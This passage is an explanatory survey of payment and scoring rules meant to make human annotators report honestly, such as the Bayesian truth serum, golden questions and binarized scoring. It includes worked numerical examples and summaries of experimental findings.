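To use these rules, the developer must know or estimate how annotators' opinions are related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer start without this knowledge. The developer pays generously at first, so that honesty is still the annotators' best choice despite the developer's uncertainty, and cuts the payments as the reports come in and the uncertainty shrinks. The proof assumes that annotators care only about their pay in the current round. An annotator who expected to work for the developer over many rounds might misreport to distort what the developer learns and keep the payments high.

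### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, solved the problem of the missing knowledge by asking the annotators for it. Each one gives her own answer and predicts how often the others will give each answer. She scores well if her answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. If she gives answer $k$, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

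where $\bar x_j$ is the share of the panel giving answer $j$, $y_j$ is her prediction of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer. The sum is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to her predictions, so it rewards her for predicting honestly. The other term rewards surprisingly common answers.

In the example with two possible reports, an annotator who finds a flaw predicts that 40% of a large panel will report one, and an annotator who finds none predicts 15%. If everyone is honest, the scores for the answers themselves are:

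| | Panel reporting "flawed" | Average prediction | Score for "flawed" | Score for "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 60% | 27% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| Sound answer | 10% | 17% | −0.50 | 0.09 |

An annotator who has found a flaw thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is poor. She expects a payoff of 0.28 from reporting "flawed" and −0.29 from reporting "fine". She does better by reporting the flaw, even though she expects to be in the minority, because she expects her colleagues to underestimate the size of that minority. An annotator who found no flaw thinks there is only a 10% chance that the answer is poor, and expects 0.03 from "fine" and −0.37 from "flawed".

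Dishonest equilibria remain here too. Cvitanić and colleagues showed that in every strict equilibrium, where any deviation would lower a player's expected score, annotators either answer honestly or swap the labels consistently, such as saying "fine" whenever they mean "flawed". A developer could notice swapped labels by checking a few answers himself. In one non-strict equilibrium, annotators read nothing, report "flawed" at random a fifth of the time, and predict that a fifth of the panel will do so. Neither report is then surprisingly common, so everyone scores 0. An honest panel also averages 0, because the positive and negative parts of the formula cancel out across the panel. The developer can raise the honest panel's average slightly by giving the predictions less weight, but the gain may not justify the effort of reading.

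The truth serum doesn't need facts to check answers against, so it could in principle be used for questions of taste. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine, and notes that such methods assume people's tastes are independent draws from a distribution whose probabilities everyone knows. The methods also need someone who likes red wine to treat her own taste as evidence that red is more popular. Annotators who think their taste in poetry is unusual may not reason this way.

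The theory also assumes a very large panel. Choice-matching, which the slides *Truth-Incentive Surveys* present as a simpler alternative, works with smaller ones. Respondents rate a product from 1 to 5 and predict how many others will give each rating. Part of a respondent's pay depends on the accuracy of her own predictions, and the rest on the accuracy of predictions by others who gave the same rating. If she thinks the product deserves a 4, she also expects the others who give it a 4 to make the most accurate predictions, so she expects to earn the most by giving it a 4 herself. But the rule pays her nothing unless the other respondents together use every rating. On a panel of five, the four others can't cover all five ratings, so she would never earn anything.

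There is some evidence that truth serums change what people say. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* gave people a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. Those claims were factually false, though, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the method would stop annotators from overstating a taste.

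### Test questions and repeated questions

Many developers use a simpler check. They plant "golden questions", whose answers they already know, among the real ones, or ask an annotator the same question twice to see whether her answers match. Golden questions catch annotators who never read much better than those who sometimes skip. Suppose a developer plants 20 comparisons and requires at least 16 right answers. An annotator who reads every question and gets 95% right will almost certainly pass, while one who flips a coin every time has a 0.6% chance. Liu and colleagues' annotator, who reads carefully 80% of the time and flips a coin otherwise, would pass 86% of the time if she were equally accurate on the questions she read.

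Neither method works when the annotators are a chatbot's own users, because the developer doesn't choose their questions and can't require them to answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests showing these users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If people generally prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, an attentive user should too, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. The developer then estimates how attentive each user is from their choices and keeps the labels from attentive users.

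This method needs many labels, because a user who clicks at random has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times out of ten. It may also discard honest users who prefer the weaker model's style. Cai and Li model only attentive and careless users, not strategic ones.

All of these checks deter carelessness more than shading. A planted question usually has an obviously better answer, and an annotator who calls it "much better" instead of "better" still gets the question right. If she always exaggerates in the same way, she also passes every consistency check. Developers could plant questions with an agreed strength, such as two answers that differ by one minor factual error, where experts grade the correct one "slightly better", and apply the quadratic score to her grade. This would catch exaggeration about facts as long as she couldn't recognise the planted questions,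 but it wouldn't work for matters of taste, where no strength is correct.

### When the annotator also cares about the result

Suppose that a driver who lives on Route A wants the app to call it congested, so that other drivers stay away. The app pays her a bonus of $b$ times the quadratic score, and raising her report from 0 to 1 would be worth $g$ to her. Her total payoff is

$$b\,[1-(x-r)^2]+g\,r.$$

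A small increase in her report gains her $g$ per unit and costs her $2b(r-p)$ per unit in expected bonus. The two are equal when

$$r = p+\frac{g}{2b}.$$

She therefore exaggerates by $g/(2b)$, or goes to the end of the scale if that comes first. No bonus removes the exaggeration completely, because the first small lie costs her almost nothing. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion and $g$ is 10 cents, her best reports are:

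| Bonus | Exaggeration | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 (end of the scale) |
| $0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| $1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| $5 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

These figures assume that the app checks every report. If it checks only one in 20, chosen at random, a $1 bonus is worth the same on average as a 5-cent bonus on every report, and she reports 1. To keep her reporting 0.75, the app would have to raise the bonus to $20 for each report it checks. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who scores only his planted questions.

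If the developer averages the reports, an annotator on a larger panel has less influence, so a smaller bonus is enough to restrain her, but he has to pay it to more people. Let $G$ be the value to each of $n$ annotators of moving the average from 0 to 1. Each then has $g = G/n$, and limiting her exaggeration to $s$ takes a bonus of $G/(2ns)$. The bonuses total $G/(2s)$, whatever the panel's size. He can recover part of this by lowering the flat fee, but annotators may not accept a fee so low that an unlucky week leaves them badly paid.

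Scores based on colleagues' reports give even less protection. In the correlated agreement example, an annotator who finds no flaw loses only 0.10 points on average by claiming to have found one, so she will do so if a bad score for the answer is worth more than that to her.

### When people know how the score works

The case for the quadratic score assumes that people maximise their average pay. Many would rather avoid risk, and for them the score isn't quite proper. Suppose an annotator's satisfaction rises with the square root of her bonus. If she is 70% sure, she does best to report about 65%, because a report nearer 50% makes her pay less variable. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, developed a way to correct people's reports for their attitude to risk and tried it on forecasts of stock prices. The correction made the stated probabilities more consistent with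 each other, but not fully consistent.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) avoids the problem by paying with a lottery. The organiser draws a random number, and the participant wins a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. If the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a report of 0.7 wins 91% of the time if the event happens and 51% of the time if it doesn't. Since she can only win the prize or not, she should maximise her chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk, and she does that by reporting her true belief.

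Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that participants who received information about this rule's incentives misreported more often. When participants chose directly between the lotteries that the rule offers, most didn't pick the one that is best in theory. The researchers' 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, reports that with full information more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers didn't give them numbers for the incentives. A replication report that reanalysed the original data confirmed that the false reports leaned towards the middle of the scale.

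These participants had nothing to gain from false reports, so they were probably misjudging the incentives, as Danz and colleagues also suspect. If someone who is 90% sure reports 0.8 instead of 0.9, her chance of winning falls from 99% to 96% if she is right, but rises from 19% to 36% if she is wrong. This lowers her overall chance of winning by 1 percentage point, because she is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, but it looks like a good trade because she could gain 17 points and lose only 3.

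Misreading the bonus in this way makes grades more moderate, so it can offset exaggeration. An annotator who wants to push a score up and also misreads the bonus might report something close to her true belief by accident, while one with no stake in the result would appear less sure than she is. Moderate grades are therefore poor evidence that a payment rule has made annotators honest.

Complicated payments may not be worth using when annotators have no stake in the outcome. The research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which incentive compatible methods did not always produce better data than asking people what they believed without offering a bonus. A developer who does use a scoring rule could tell annotators that honesty maximises their expected bonus and leave out the formula. This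 may work for a single session, but annotators who see their bonuses every week can compare them with their grades and may draw the wrong conclusions.
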